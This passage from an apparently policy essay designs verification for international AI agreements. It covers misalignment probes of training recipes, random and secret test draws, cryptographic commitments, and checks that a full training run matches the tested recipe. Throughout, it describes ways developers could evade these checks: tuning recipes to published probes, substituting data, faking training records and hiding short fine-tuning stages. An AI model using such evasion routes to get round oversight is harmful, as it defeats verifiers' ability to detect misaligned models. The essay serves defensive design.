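In 2017 the EU began to replace the old test with one closer to real driving, the Worldwide harmonised Light vehicle Test Procedure. By then the gap had reached about 40%, according to the European Commission's *Commission report under Article 12(3) of Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2024). For petrol and diesel cars registered in 2021 it was 21.2%, so the new test roughly halved it. The Commission used readings from fuel meters built into 617,194 cars, 7.2% of that year's registrations, and warns that these cars were heavier than average. It had expected a gap of about 16% even without tuning, because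 a laboratory test can't reproduce everything that affects a car on the road.

ICCT had predicted the halving, but its director Peter Mock also warned in 2017 that loopholes in the new test could let the gap grow again (CleanTechnica, 2017). The gap has hardly grown for conventional cars. Using meter readings from about 8 million cars, Díaz and colleagues found that it was 18% for 2021 and 19% for 2023. For plug-in hybrids, which have both an engine and a battery that drivers can charge, the gap rose from 265% to 401%. The official calculation assumes that people drive these cars on electricity much more than they do.

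The low fuel use of plug-in hybrids depends on how often owners charge them, and the laboratory test relies on a mistaken assumption about this. A car that burns little fuel when charged every night may burn a lot when never charged, and repeating the test won't reveal the difference. The mistake also matters more as manufacturers sell more of these cars. A probe protocol could fail in the same way if its designers made a wrong assumption about how much safety training follows a recipe.

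This history shows that a better protocol can remove much of a gap that has built up over years, but a verifier will notice a new gap only if it keeps measuring outside the test. The EU has required fuel meters in new cars since 2021 for this purpose.

### A published test that nobody updated

Publishing a protocol can also do harm by making the protocol hard to change. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are companies that buy or guarantee American home loans. From 2002 their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), used a stress test to decide how much capital they needed to survive ten bad years. The law required the test to be specific enough that anyone with the data could reproduce it, so OFHEO published every equation, parameter and scenario.

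Both companies had more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters that the rule was in force. In September 2008 the government declared them insolvent, and the U.S. Treasury eventually gave them $187.5 billion. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen) reconstructs the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three quarters of the companies' business. Defaults during the crisis were four to five times as high as the test predicted.

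They blame two features of the test. OFHEO had estimated its parameters from mortgages issued between 1979 and 1997 and never updated them, although lending practices had changed. The test's worst case was also too mild. In that scenario, house prices rose for the first ten quarters and then fell by 11%, while actual prices fell by 18%. With regular updates and additional data such as credit scores, the test would have shown a shortage of capital a year earlier. If it had also used the actual fall in prices, it would have shown the shortage by the end of 2006, almost two years before the companies failed.

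This only partly supports the case against publication. Frame and colleagues suggest that full disclosure made updates slow and cumbersome, and that it would have allowed the companies to take risks the model didn't capture. But they don't show that either company tuned its lending to the formulas. Old parameters would have given bad forecasts even if OFHEO had kept them secret. The regulator was also weak because it depended for its annual budget on Congress, where the two companies had great influence.

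A probe protocol could fail in this way even if nobody tried to evade it. If an agreement fixed an 8-billion-parameter reference model in 2026 and its members had to vote on every change, the verifier might still be using that model in 2033, when developers were training very different ones. The agreement therefore needs to set a date by which the verifier must recalibrate the published protocol against larger runs, and to let the verifier change the protocol without reopening the agreement.

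### When tuning is just compliance

Some experts think worries about gaming a published test are exaggerated. Guynn (2019), in *A Case for Full Model, Scenario and Results Transparency*, argues that the Federal Reserve, which then disclosed only part of its stress tests for banks, should disclose nearly everything. Guynn, who heads the financial institutions group of the law firm Davis Polk, thinks much of what people call gaming can't be told apart from compliance. For example, drivers who average 74.9 when the speed limit is 75 are obeying the limit.

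He accepts that a bank might change its test result without changing its risk, but would deal with this through specific prohibitions and penalties instead of secrecy. Openness also lets outside experts find errors in the models and lets banks see the consequences of a decision before they make it. On the OFHEO case, he replies that the regulator failed to update its test because of its weakness, not its openness. He makes an exception for tests of how banks withstand an unexpected market shock. Such a test makes no sense if banks know the shock in advance, so the regulator may keep its details secret until the date on which it measures the banks' positions.

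Much of this applies to training recipes. Most developers who rehearse a probe will do so to find and fix problems, which is what the agreement should aim for. Similarly, The Decoder quotes LMArena's operators as calling private testing on their leaderboard "a positive thing" if it helps developers match people's preferences.

The speed-limit comparison is weaker because a speed limit applies directly to the thing it is meant to control. A car that slows from 80 to 74.9 is slower. A recipe whose measured effect falls from 7 points to 4 has improved in the probe, but the agreement is meant to control the full run. If a developer removes the most harmful examples from its data and the effect in the full run falls from 12 points to 4.5, the developer has complied, even if it did so only to pass. If the effect in the full run stays at 12, the developer has lowered the probe result without reducing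 the danger. The verifier can tell these cases apart without knowing the developer's motives, but it needs evidence from outside the published test.

### Comparing published and fresh probes

Penalties work only if the verifier can detect tuning. One way to detect it is to test each recipe on both the published probe and a fresh one. The verifier writes the fresh questions to the same specification, but only after the developer has submitted the recipe. If the effect is much larger on the fresh questions, the recipe may have been tuned to the published ones. The same trained models can answer both sets, so the comparison needs no extra training runs. There is no known experiment using this method with misalignment probes.

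However, the fresh questions may be harder. Blum and Hardt examined a competition on the website Kaggle, with 200 teams and 1,785 valid submissions. The organisers used 3,600 items for the public leaderboard and 8,400 for the final ranking. The top 50 submissions generally did slightly worse on the public items, the opposite of what tuning would produce. Blum and Hardt concluded that the public set probably contained more hard examples by chance.

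The verifier therefore has to measure how large the gap is for recipes that nobody has tuned. Suppose it tests 20 of these, and the effect is on average 1 point larger on the fresh questions than on the published ones, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between recipes. A new submission then shows an effect of 4 points on the published questions and 9 on the fresh ones. Only about 1 in 100 untuned recipes would show a gap of 5 points or more.

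The verifier can stop the recipe without this calculation, because 9 points is above the pass mark whatever the reason. It can use the gap to decide whether to investigate the developer and whether the published questions still measure what they should. With 100 submissions a year, the verifier could detect a half-point rise in the average gap from one year to the next, even if no single recipe stood out. A steady rise like the one in the fuel figures would be a reason to replace the published questions.

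An honest developer can show a large gap too. If a rehearsal reveals that a model gives dangerous answers about medicine, the developer may add training data to correct them. The model will then probably improve most on questions like those in the published probe. Singh and colleagues also point out that developers commonly finish with several candidate models and have to choose one. A developer who chooses the candidate with the best score on the published probe will tend to do worse on a fresh test, even without meaning to deceive. If the verifier tests several hundred recipes a year, chance alone will produce a few gaps of 5 points. A large gap should therefore lead to more tests and a request for the developer's records of its private runs, but a penalty would need further evidence.

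The absence of a gap is also hard to interpret, because the result depends on what the verifier changes in the fresh probe.

| Why the recipe passed the published probe | New seeds only | New questions, same trained models | New model size, training length or data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky runs | Larger effect likely | The luck may remain | Larger effect likely, since the runs are new |
| Fit to the published questions | Still passes | Larger effect likely | May still pass if the questions are the same |
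| Effect needs a condition the probe lacks | Still passes | Still passes | Larger effect only if the new probe meets that condition |
| Real improvement | Still passes | Usually still passes | Usually still passes |

For example, the earlier recipe with the logistic curve would look harmless on both sets of questions at 8 billion parameters. The verifier would see no sign of tuning unless one of its fresh probes used a much larger model.

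## Keeping probes secret or drawing them at random

A fresh probe reveals tuning only if the developer couldn't predict it. The verifier can keep the whole protocol secret, or publish the protocol and hide only the questions. It can also publish a large pool of possible tests and draw some at random after the developer submits a recipe.

### What each arrangement hides

With a secret protocol, the developer doesn't know the reference model, the settings, the questions or the pass mark, so it can't tune its recipe to the test. But honest developers can't run the test themselves to find and fix faults before they submit, and outside experts can't check whether it measures anything useful. A single leak ruins the protocol, and the verifier may not notice the leak.

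Hiding only the questions is less drastic. The developer can still prepare with its own questions, but it can't fit the recipe to the exact ones in the test. The verifier has to keep writing new questions. Hiding them also doesn't help catch effects that depend on other conditions, such as a larger model.

A random draw hides only which tests the verifier will use, and nobody can leak that in advance because the verifier doesn't know it either. The developer may rehearse on the entire pool, but to be sure of passing, it must keep the effect below the pass mark under every condition there. If those conditions resemble real full runs, a recipe that passes all of them is probably close to harmless. The verifier has to do more work, though, because it must calibrate every condition and run many probes for each recipe.

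The verifier can combine these arrangements by drawing the test conditions from a public pool and the questions from a secret one. This guards against recipes fitted to either the questions or one set of conditions.

### How many draws expose a recipe

Suppose each condition in the pool specifies a reference model, a learning rate, a training length and a sample of the data. A recipe's effect exceeds the pass mark under 10% of these conditions. One random draw misses all of them 90% of the time, so the chance that k draws expose the recipe is:

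1 − 0.9ᵏ

The chance of exposing the recipe is 65% with 10 draws, 90% with 22 and 95% with 29. The formula assumes a large pool. With only 100 conditions and no repeats, the chance with 22 draws is 93%. For a short fine-tuning recipe, 60 runs under each of 22 conditions would take about ten days on one H100 chip with an 8-billion-parameter model, and longer if some conditions involve larger models.

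More draws also mean more false alarms. If a harmless recipe has a 5% chance of failing under each condition, it has a 68% chance of failing at least one of 22. The verifier can repeat any failed probe with new seeds and stop the recipe only if it fails again, which lowers the false-alarm rate over 22 draws to about 5%. If the harmful conditions trigger an alarm 95% of the time, repeating failed probes lowers the chance of catching the evasive recipe only from 89% to 88%.

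A developer can respond by searching for a recipe that fails under fewer conditions. If the share of conditions under which it fails drops from 10% to 1%, 22 draws expose the recipe only 20% of the time, and the verifier would need 230 draws to expose it 90% of the time.

Drawing more often doesn't help if none of the conditions in the pool would reveal the effect. If the largest model in the pool has 70 billion parameters, for example, the verifier could test the recipe with the logistic curve under every condition and still pass it. If a tenth of the conditions used a 235-billion-parameter model, 22 draws would include at least one of them 90% of the time.

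A completely random draw is also wasteful when the verifier already knows which conditions are most likely to reveal harm. In that example, 22 draws include the largest model 2.2 times on average, but 10% of the time they don't include it. If the verifier always makes two draws from the large-model conditions and 20 from the rest, it trains slightly fewer large models on average and never leaves them out. It can still choose the conditions within each group at random.

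### When the risk of detection deters evasion

A test can prevent evasion even if it wouldn't catch every evader, provided that the expected penalty outweighs the expected gain. If d is the chance of detection, P the penalty and G the gain from evading successfully, a developer who weighs these averages will be deterred when:

d × P > (1 − d) × G

The table shows how large the penalty has to be for the recipe that fails under 10% of the conditions.

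| Draws | Chance of detection | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9 |
| 3 | 27% | 2.7 |
| 10 | 65% | 0.54 |
| 22 | 90% | 0.11 |
| 29 | 95% | 0.05 |

For a recipe that fails under none of the conditions, d is zero and no penalty is large enough.

Refusal alone is a weak penalty, because the developer loses only what it spent on the attempt and can try again with another recipe. If each harmful recipe has a 90% chance of being detected, a developer who submits ten has a 65% chance of getting at least one through. The agreement needs to limit submissions or increase the penalty with each failure.

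Deterrence is weakest when the gain is very large. A government that believes a more powerful model would give it a decisive military advantage may not be deterred by any penalty other states could realistically impose. If the largest enforceable penalty is a tenth of the gain, the verifier needs a detection rate above 91%. This calculation holds only if developers know the detection rate, so the verifier may want to publish it even if it keeps the questions secret.

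Heavy penalties may also deter honest developers from using useful methods, because a developer can't always predict whether its recipe will fail.

### How a secret test can discourage useful methods

Economists have studied this problem in bank stress tests. In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, Leitner and Williams (2020) present what they believe is the first formal analysis of whether regulators should show banks the models used in the tests.

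They imagine a bank that can buy a safe asset or a risky one. The bank knows what the risky asset would be worth in a crisis, but the regulator has only an imperfect estimate from its model. The bank always prefers the risky asset, while society prefers it only if its value in a crisis is high enough. The bank always passes the regulator's test if it buys the safe asset. If it buys the risky one, it passes if the regulator's estimate reaches a pass mark, which the bank knows in advance. If it fails, it has to switch to the safe asset and bear a cost.

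If the regulator reveals its estimate beforehand, the bank buys any risky asset that will pass, even one it knows to be bad. Leitner and Williams call this gaming. If the regulator keeps the estimate secret, the bank buys the risky asset only when:

p × u ≥ (1 − p) × c

Here p is the chance of passing, u is the bank's profit from the asset and c is the penalty for failing. Under this condition, the bank goes ahead when its expected profit is at least as large as its expected penalty, which is the reverse of the deterrence condition. Better assets are more likely to pass, so secrecy makes the bank rely on what it knows about the assets and avoid the worst ones. But the bank may also avoid some good assets because their chance of passing isn't high enough.

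The same reasoning applies to training methods. Suppose a developer gains 10 units if a new method passes a secret probe and loses 30 if it fails. The developer will submit only methods with at least a 75% chance of passing. The percentages below are invented.

| Method | Chance of passing a strict probe | Chance of passing an easier probe |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 40% | 50% |
| Useful, but hard to judge | 70% | 80% |
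| Useful and clearly harmless | 90% | 95% |

With the strict probe, the developer submits only the last method, so society loses the other useful one. The easier probe leads it to submit both useful methods and still avoid the harmful one. If the verifier revealed the results in advance, the developer would use the harmful method whenever that method was going to pass. This is the idea behind the paper's first main result, that a regulator who can choose the pass mark freely always does better with complete secrecy than with complete disclosure.

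Leitner and Williams show that even with the best pass mark, banks still buy some assets that are slightly bad for society. The regulator must also sometimes fail a bank whose asset looks worthwhile, because banks are careful only if they expect the regulator to carry out its threat to fail them. A verifier would find it hard to defend such a failure to a developer with a harmless recipe.

Partial disclosure can be better than complete secrecy. A regulator could publish a list of assets that are certain to pass and say nothing about the rest. Banks would then be more cautious about unlisted assets but would buy anything on the list, including assets they know to be bad. The final version of the paper, Leitner and Williams (2023), finds that some disclosure may be best when banks have a strong appetite for risk or when a shortage of capital does little damage. If the pass mark is fixed and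 makes banks too cautious, the regulator should instead list some assets that are certain to fail, which makes banks less afraid to buy the others.

For training recipes, these lists would be a whitelist and a blacklist. In this model, a whitelist is risky if a listed method could still produce a badly misaligned full-size model, because developers would use the method even when they had reasons to doubt it. A blacklist of known tainted methods seems safer, and it would reassure honest developers who work on other methods.

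The main result may not carry over, however. An easier probe means a pass mark above 5 points, which an agreement may not allow. Secrecy also works in the model because the bank knows the asset's true value and acts on it, whereas a developer may not know what its recipe will do in the full run. Leitner and Williams also find that full transparency is better than secrecy if banks differ enough and the regulator must use the same pass mark for all. Developers range from small companies to governments, so a single secret pass mark could deter some too much and others too little.

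### Why the Federal Reserve gave up secrecy

Whoever keeps a test secret also needs the consent of the people being judged, or at least enough power to resist them. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, began stress-testing large banks after the 2008 financial crisis and uses the results to help set each bank's capital requirement. At first it described its models only in broad terms. Later it released some equations and key variables but kept the full models secret, partly to stop banks from gaming the tests.

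Banks complained that the tests were subjective, and their industry sued the Fed in 2024 (Schroeder, 2026, *Fed's Bowman says changes to bank stress test coming soon*). Michelle Bowman, who heads supervision at the Fed, largely agreed. She criticized limited transparency, large changes from year to year and "the absence of any meaningful appeals process", according to ABA Banking Journal (2025), the magazine of one of the plaintiffs. She was disappointed that it had taken a lawsuit to make the Fed act.

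In October 2025 the Federal Reserve's board proposed publishing full documentation of its stress test models every year and inviting public comment on the scenarios and on any important change to the models. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) argues that banks could then plan their capital better and lend more. In his *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025), Governor Waller also expected greater confidence in the fairness of the test.

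Michael Barr, another governor, voted against the proposal. In his *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) predicts that banks will move into assets whose risks the published models underestimate. They could also make their accounts look safer for the test, or buy temporary protection that they couldn't maintain in a real crisis. If every bank relies on the Fed's models, many may end up with the same risky assets. Similarly, a published probe could lead developers to all adopt recipes with the same undetected fault.

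Two of Barr's other objections don't depend on gaming. Banks will complain about models that overstate their losses but not about models that understate them, so public comment could steadily weaken the test. The Fed also can't make a published model secret again. Barr calculated that the proposed changes to three groups of models would have raised the banks' projected capital by about $115 billion in the 2024 or 2025 test. The Fed said a change to its revenue model would largely offset this, but Barr doubted that the offset would last.

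Disclosure soon caused a delay. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) decided to leave capital requirements unchanged until 2027, when it could use models revised to reflect public comments. Bowman said this would let the Fed correct any deficiencies first. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, saw the delay as the stagnation he had warned about, because requirements would no longer reflect the banks' current risks. All 32 banks passed the 2026 test, the Federal Reserve (2026) announced in June, but the results did not affect how much capital they needed.

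The board approved the final rules by six votes to one on 30 September 2026 (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*), with Barr again dissenting. *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*, a Brazilian news report from TNOnline, lists the main provisions. Every year the Fed will ask for comments on the scenarios and on important changes to the models. It will test banks with large trading businesses against two different market shocks and count whichever causes the bigger loss. From 2028 it will average each bank's two most recent results. The Fed expects capital requirements to vary about half as much from year to year, with no material change in their total.

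The two market shocks are a useful precedent for probes. A bank that has protected itself against one shock gains little if the other does more damage. A verifier can likewise count the worst result across all test conditions, as it does with the three learning rates. Averaging the results would be a mistake, because a recipe with a 9-point effect under one condition and none under another would average 4.5 points and pass.

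It is too early to know whether disclosure will lead to gaming, since the Fed will first use the new models in 2027. The case does show that even a regulator with strong legal powers can lose the ability to keep its test secret. States that distrust a secret probe could refuse to join the agreement, or leave it, without having to sue. The Chinese financial journalist 鲍 reports in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* that Christopher Appel, a former Fed official at the think tank Better Markets, wants the Fed to stop setting capital requirements with the test and instead use it as a flexible way to find weaknesses. A verifier could similarly use secret probes to decide which recipes need further testing, but refuse a recipe only on the basis of tests it is willing to publish.

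### A draw that neither side controls

States may accept a hidden test more readily if they can use cryptographic commitments to check afterwards that nobody manipulated it. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, the file's fingerprint. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. A developer can therefore publish a recipe's fingerprint without revealing the recipe, and can't swap the recipe later without being detected.

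A developer may be able to work out a short or predictable file from its fingerprint. If a test question has only a thousand plausible versions, the developer can calculate the fingerprint of each and see which one matches. The verifier prevents this by adding a long string of random characters to the question before calculating the fingerprint.

With commitments, the verifier and developer can carry out the test in this order:

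1. The verifier publishes the pool of conditions, the number of draws and the pass mark. It writes several sets of questions and publishes a separate fingerprint for each set.
2. The developer publishes the fingerprint of its recipe.
3. The verifier and the developer each choose a long secret number and publish its fingerprint.
4. The verifier reveals its number, and then the developer reveals its own. A published formula converts the sum of the two numbers into a choice of conditions, question sets and random seeds.
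5. The developer hands over the recipe. The verifier checks it against the fingerprint and runs the probes.
6. The verifier publishes the verdict and the questions it used, and never uses those questions again.

The verifier writes the questions before the developer submits a recipe, so it can't tailor them to fail a particular developer. The test conditions are drawn only after the recipe is submitted, which prevents the developer from choosing a version to suit them.

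The secret numbers need fingerprints because otherwise whoever announced their number second could choose the result. Suppose the pool has 100 conditions and the last two digits of the sum select one. If the verifier announces 37 and the developer wants condition 12, the developer can answer 75. Once both have committed to their numbers, neither can change them. Each party should also include its name in the text it fingerprints. Otherwise the developer could copy the verifier's fingerprint and later reveal the same number, so the sum would always be even and half the conditions could never come up.

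The developer learns the result of the draw first, because it sees the verifier's number before revealing its own. If it doesn't like the selected conditions, it might claim to have lost its number. The agreement should therefore count the probe as failed if the developer doesn't reveal its number or hand over the recipe. The verifier gains nothing by refusing to reveal its number, because it has to do so before it learns the developer's.

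An official who wants to help a developer could still tell it the verifier's number in advance. Member states can guard against this by each adding a number, because the sum is unpredictable if even one contributor keeps its number secret. The last state to reveal its number could then spoil a draw it disliked by refusing to reveal it. If the others repeat the draw without that state, it gains only one extra attempt. But if 22 draws would normally catch an evasive recipe 90% of the time, that extra attempt raises the recipe's chance of escape from 10% to 19%. A state that refuses should therefore face a penalty.

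This procedure uses standard cryptographic methods, but nobody is known to have tried it with training recipes. The fingerprints also can't show that the questions are fair, because a biased verifier could commit to a bad set of questions as easily as a good one. Other states can discover the bias only when they see the published questions, so the verifier should also publish how recipes known to be harmless scored on them.

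### Leaks, verdicts and appeals

Unlike a random draw that hasn't happened yet, the secret questions can leak. Suppose 20 people know the questions and each has a 1% chance per year of leaking them. The chance of at least one leak is 18% in the first year and 63% over five years. If the verifier writes new questions every three months, each set has about a 5% chance of leaking while it is still useful.

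Testing in quarterly rounds would make such frequent replacement practical. All developers would commit to their recipes by the same deadline, and the verifier would test every recipe with the same new questions. If each round used 240 questions, the same as the number of sentences Schreiber and Goldstein used, the verifier would need 960 questions a year, regardless of how many recipes it tested. Some honest developers would have to wait up to three months for a test.

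Rival states could each write half of the questions, which would also help expose leaks. If one state gave its half to its own developers, their recipes would tend to do better on those questions than on the other half. The verifier could compare this gap with the gap for other countries' recipes, as it does with published and fresh questions. Each state would also know that its rival hadn't written the whole test.

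A pass or fail reveals only a little about the test, as the counting argument for reused tests shows, but an honest developer needs to know why its recipe failed. The verifier can more easily explain the failure in full if it retires the questions, because the details then relate to a test it will never use again. However, the old questions still show what the next ones are likely to resemble. After five years the archive would contain 4,800 questions, nearly as many as the insecure-code dataset has examples, and a developer could use them to train models to answer that type of question well. The verifier therefore needs to vary the type of question from time to time as well as the wording.

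One of Bowman's complaints about the Fed's secret test was that it lacked appeals, and a probe would face the same complaint. Publishing the used questions lets a developer repeat a failed probe and check the grading for mistakes. If the developer appeals, a panel should repeat the probe under the same condition with new seeds, because drawing new conditions would give an evasive recipe a second chance to pass.

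Appeals can also weaken the test, as Barr expects public comment to weaken the Fed's. Developers will challenge probes that wrongly fail their recipes, but they have no reason to report probes that wrongly pass them. If only wrongful failures lead to corrections, the protocol will become more lenient every year. Other states and independent researchers should therefore have the right to challenge a pass, with access to the retired questions and enough computing power to repeat the probe.

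## Checking the full training run against the tested recipe

A probe result applies to a full run only if the developer uses the same recipe in both. A developer could submit a harmless dataset for the probe and train the large model on another, add a training stage afterwards, or skip the safety training that kept the effect low in the probe. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the verifier's work into confirming that declared training took place as described and complies with the rules, and confirming that the developer did no other training.

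### What the developer declares

*Article IV* of MIRI's draft treaty shows what a declaration could contain. It would require states to report every training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations before it starts, with all the training code and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors could examine all the data under supervision, with logged access and safeguards to prevent copying. If the inspectors don't get enough access, their agency could refuse the run. During training, the agency could ask for checkpoints, and it could order a pause if it sees worrying capabilities or behaviour.

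A probe rule would link this report to the earlier test. The developer should give one fingerprint covering the tested recipe's data, rewards, code and order of stages, which stay the same at scale. It would separately list the starting model and the settings it adapts to that model's size, because a fingerprint that included them would never match.

Two provisions of the draft don't suit a probe rule. If the agency doesn't respond within 30 days or ask for more time, the run counts as approved, so untested recipes could be approved just because the agency has a backlog. The draft's reporting threshold is too high to catch short fine-tuning stages, so the duty to report a recipe should depend on the size of the model as well as the compute.

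### When a change needs a new probe

Long training runs rarely go exactly to plan. Under Article IV, the agency approves a set of small modifications in advance, and the developer reports each one when using it. The draft doesn't define "small", and the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. In experiments described earlier, a slightly higher learning rate reversed the ranking of two datasets, and 200 benign examples suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code.

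A change to the recipe should require a new probe only if the earlier probe didn't cover it. If the verifier tested three learning rates, the developer can use any rate between the lowest and highest. The developer only needs to log a restart after a hardware failure. The verifier should run a new probe if the developer uses new data, changes the reward, reorders the training stages, removes a safety stage or trains for longer than the earlier probe covered.

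The developer can avoid most delays by submitting likely variants of the recipe before the run, since probes of short recipes take little compute. Some changes can't wait, such as removing corrupted data halfway through the run. The verifier could let the developer continue and withhold clearance of the finished model until the changed recipe passes a new probe, but then the large model might exist before anyone knows the result.

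Small changes also add up, as separately tested components do. A probe with 30 pairs of runs has a random error of about 0.7 points, so it can't reliably detect a change that adds half a point. The verifier should therefore apply the cumulative rule here too and periodically probe the recipe with all its changes included.

### Re-running parts of the training

A declaration can be false, so the verifier also needs evidence of what the developer's chips actually computed. It can get this by repeating parts of the run:

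1. During training, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint, the extra state needed to resume from it, and a record of the data used since the last one.
2. It publishes fingerprints of these files, so that it can't alter them later.
3. The verifier then draws some segments at random. A segment is the training between two neighbouring checkpoints.
4. On a computer that both sides trust, the verifier loads the first checkpoint, repeats the training and compares the result with the second checkpoint.
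5. It checks that the code and data belong to the tested recipe.

*SciCheck* (2026) uses this method to verify scientific training runs. It measures the distance between the endpoints of the repeated and recorded segments, relative to how far the model moved during the segment. A large gap means someone altered the updates, used other data or never ran the segment. To save storage, the developer publishes its fingerprints after each full pass through the data, then deletes the segments the verifier didn't draw. A large language model may see most of its training text only once, so a verifier would need to draw segments more often than once per pass. A single checkpoint of a 671-billion-parameter model takes up about 1.3 terabytes without the extra state.

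Honest repeats of the same training don't match exactly, because different chips add numbers in different orders and round them differently. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, measured these differences in honest runs on ten kinds of hardware set-up and rejected a segment only if its gradients differed by more than this tolerance. The method caught every attack they tried and added 14.3% computing overhead. When they reused the tolerance in new set-ups, it wrongly rejected 0.055% of honest results on average and 1.1% in the worst case. If these rates apply to each segment independently, the chance of at least one false alarm in a check of 100 honest segments is 5% at the average rate and 67% at the worst. The method also misses changes that don't show up in the gradients.

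The number of segments to check depends on how much of the run the developer might have altered. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) record a fingerprint of the model at every training step and repeat 1% of the steps. In their tests, this detected harmful amounts of added, removed or substituted data almost every time. It slowed training by at most 19% for a 2-billion-parameter model split across several chips, a set-up that suits the method. But the insecure-code runs lasted only 40 steps. If a developer secretly changed a stage of that length, a 1% check would include an altered step only 33% of the time. The verifier should therefore repeat short stages in full and randomly sample steps from the long main training.

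### How a developer could fake the record

A training record may be false even if the verifier can reproduce it. Baker and colleagues explain that producing the record without doing the declared training must also be impractical. They suggest several extra checks, including requiring a verifiably random starting point and data order, and searching for sudden jumps in the model's parameters.

Another check uses the fact that models temporarily memorize the data they have just trained on. In a 2023 method by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud for proving which data a developer used, the verifier tests whether each checkpoint predicts its most recent training data unusually well. This takes little compute, so the verifier can test every segment and detect a record assembled from two different runs. A random sample of segments would probably miss the point where the runs were joined. However, Liu and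 Sharma found that the check doesn't reliably detect added data, because a model can memorize all the declared examples and still have trained on others. This is a serious gap for a probe rule, since adding an undeclared component is an obvious way to defeat the probe.

The declared code may be deceptive too. Baker and colleagues give the example of a program that appears to train a model but loads parameters prepared elsewhere. They propose dividing the code into the standard parts of training and running each one in isolation, so that the parameters can change only through calculated gradients. They also suggest tracing random samples of the training data to their sources. These checks are harder for reinforcement learning, in which the model often generates its own training data and nobody can fix the order of the data in advance.

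### Finding training that the record leaves out

Repeating the recorded segments shows that the declared training happened, but does not rule out other, undeclared work. One way to detect such work is compute accounting, in which the verifier compares the total work done by a data centre's chips with the work its owner declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a related check. A device would fingerprint all data entering and leaving a data centre, and the developer would later have to show that its declared work accounts for that traffic.

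Compute accounting works better for large training runs than for short stages. Fine-tuning a 671-billion-parameter model on the 5,400 code examples would take about 15 chip-hours on H100s at 40% of their rated speed. A data centre with 10,000 chips provides 240,000 chip-hours a day, so a 1% error in the accounts could hide 160 such stages each day. The developer could also run the extra stage somewhere else. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to become unworkable as violations need less compute.

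It is more practical to track the model after training. An extra training stage changes the parameters, so the model in use would no longer match the fingerprint of the last recorded checkpoint. Checking this requires monitoring how developers use their models. In the MIRI working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya describes devices that record fingerprints of a data centre's internal traffic. The verifier could later repeat a randomly chosen piece of work to see which model did it. One reply in the discussion of the paper's forum version, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, suggests starting with such checks on models in use, and auditing finished models until methods for verifying training are ready. These checks would expose a substituted model only after someone had trained it, and only if it ran in the monitored data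 centres.

### How ready these methods are

| Check | What it can detect | Main gap | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading declared code and data | A declared recipe that differs from the tested one | False declarations | Possible with enough access for inspectors |
| Memory of recent data | Missing data and records joined from different runs | Added data | Limited experiments |
| Repeating random segments | False data, altered updates and training that never happened | Short altered stages | Tested on small models |
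| Compute accounting | Large undeclared runs in known data centres | Short stages and hidden chips | Needs research and new equipment |
| Fingerprint of the model in use | A substituted model or an extra stage | Use outside monitored data centres | Working design |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any violation that insiders know about | Loyal or frightened staff | Needs little preparation |

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that most verification methods need years of research and development. They call the mutually trusted data centre needed to repeat segments of training "a tall order", but think physical inspections can often replace missing technology. Baker and colleagues likewise expect that the technical checks could be circumvented until there is much more progress. *Verification for International AI Governance*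 (2025), a report from Oxford, concludes more optimistically that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances. These views may differ partly because checking that a training run matches a recipe takes more information than checking a limit on the number of chips.

The 2026 experiments are real progress, but the largest model Liu and Sharma tested is less than 1/300 the size of a 671-billion-parameter model. Their practical version also assumes that the developer can't tamper with a protected program on its own computers, but a hostile government might be able to.

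Checking a full training run against the tested recipe requires both approval before training and repetition of the declared work. Of the eight proposed agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four require the approval, three include the repetition, and only MIRI's 2025 agreement has both.

### Permitting compute in stages

Confirming that the full run uses the tested recipe doesn't help if the small probe's result was wrong. Staged testing reduces that risk by approving a recipe for a limited amount of compute, then measuring the result before approving more.

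Suppose a developer plans to train a 671-billion-parameter model and must first train three smaller ones, with ten times as much compute at each step. If the amount of training text grows in proportion to the model's size, each step multiplies the parameter count by about 3.2. The last column assumes that the recipe's effect follows the invented logistic curve from earlier.

| Model size | Compute, as a share of the full run | Share of total compute spent when the test occurs | Effect (points) |
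|---|---|---|---|
| 21 billion | 0.1% | 0.09% | 0.3 |
| 67 billion | 1% | 1% | 1.8 |
| 212 billion | 10% | 10% | 7.1 |
| 671 billion | 100% | 100% | 12.0 |

The third test stops the recipe with 90% of the compute unspent. (By the usual rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, the two largest runs would exceed the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations. They would need an exemption, for which Article IV requires a two-thirds vote of the agency's council.)

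The table leaves out control runs. Adding one at each of the three smaller sizes would raise the compute for the preliminary runs from 11% to 22% of the full run's. With a single pair of runs at 212 billion parameters, the verifier would still wrongly pass the recipe about 30% of the time, if the difference between paired runs has the usual standard deviation of 4 points. Seven pairs would reduce this to 8% but use 40% more compute than the full run. These figures apply to recipes for a model's main training. Fine-tuning recipes that are short take little enough compute for the verifier to repeat the runs.

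Smaller steps would make surprises less likely, but they take more compute. If compute grows by a factor of r at each step, a long series of preliminary runs takes about 1/(r − 1) times as much compute as the full run. That is 11% for tenfold steps, 50% for threefold steps and 100% for doubling.

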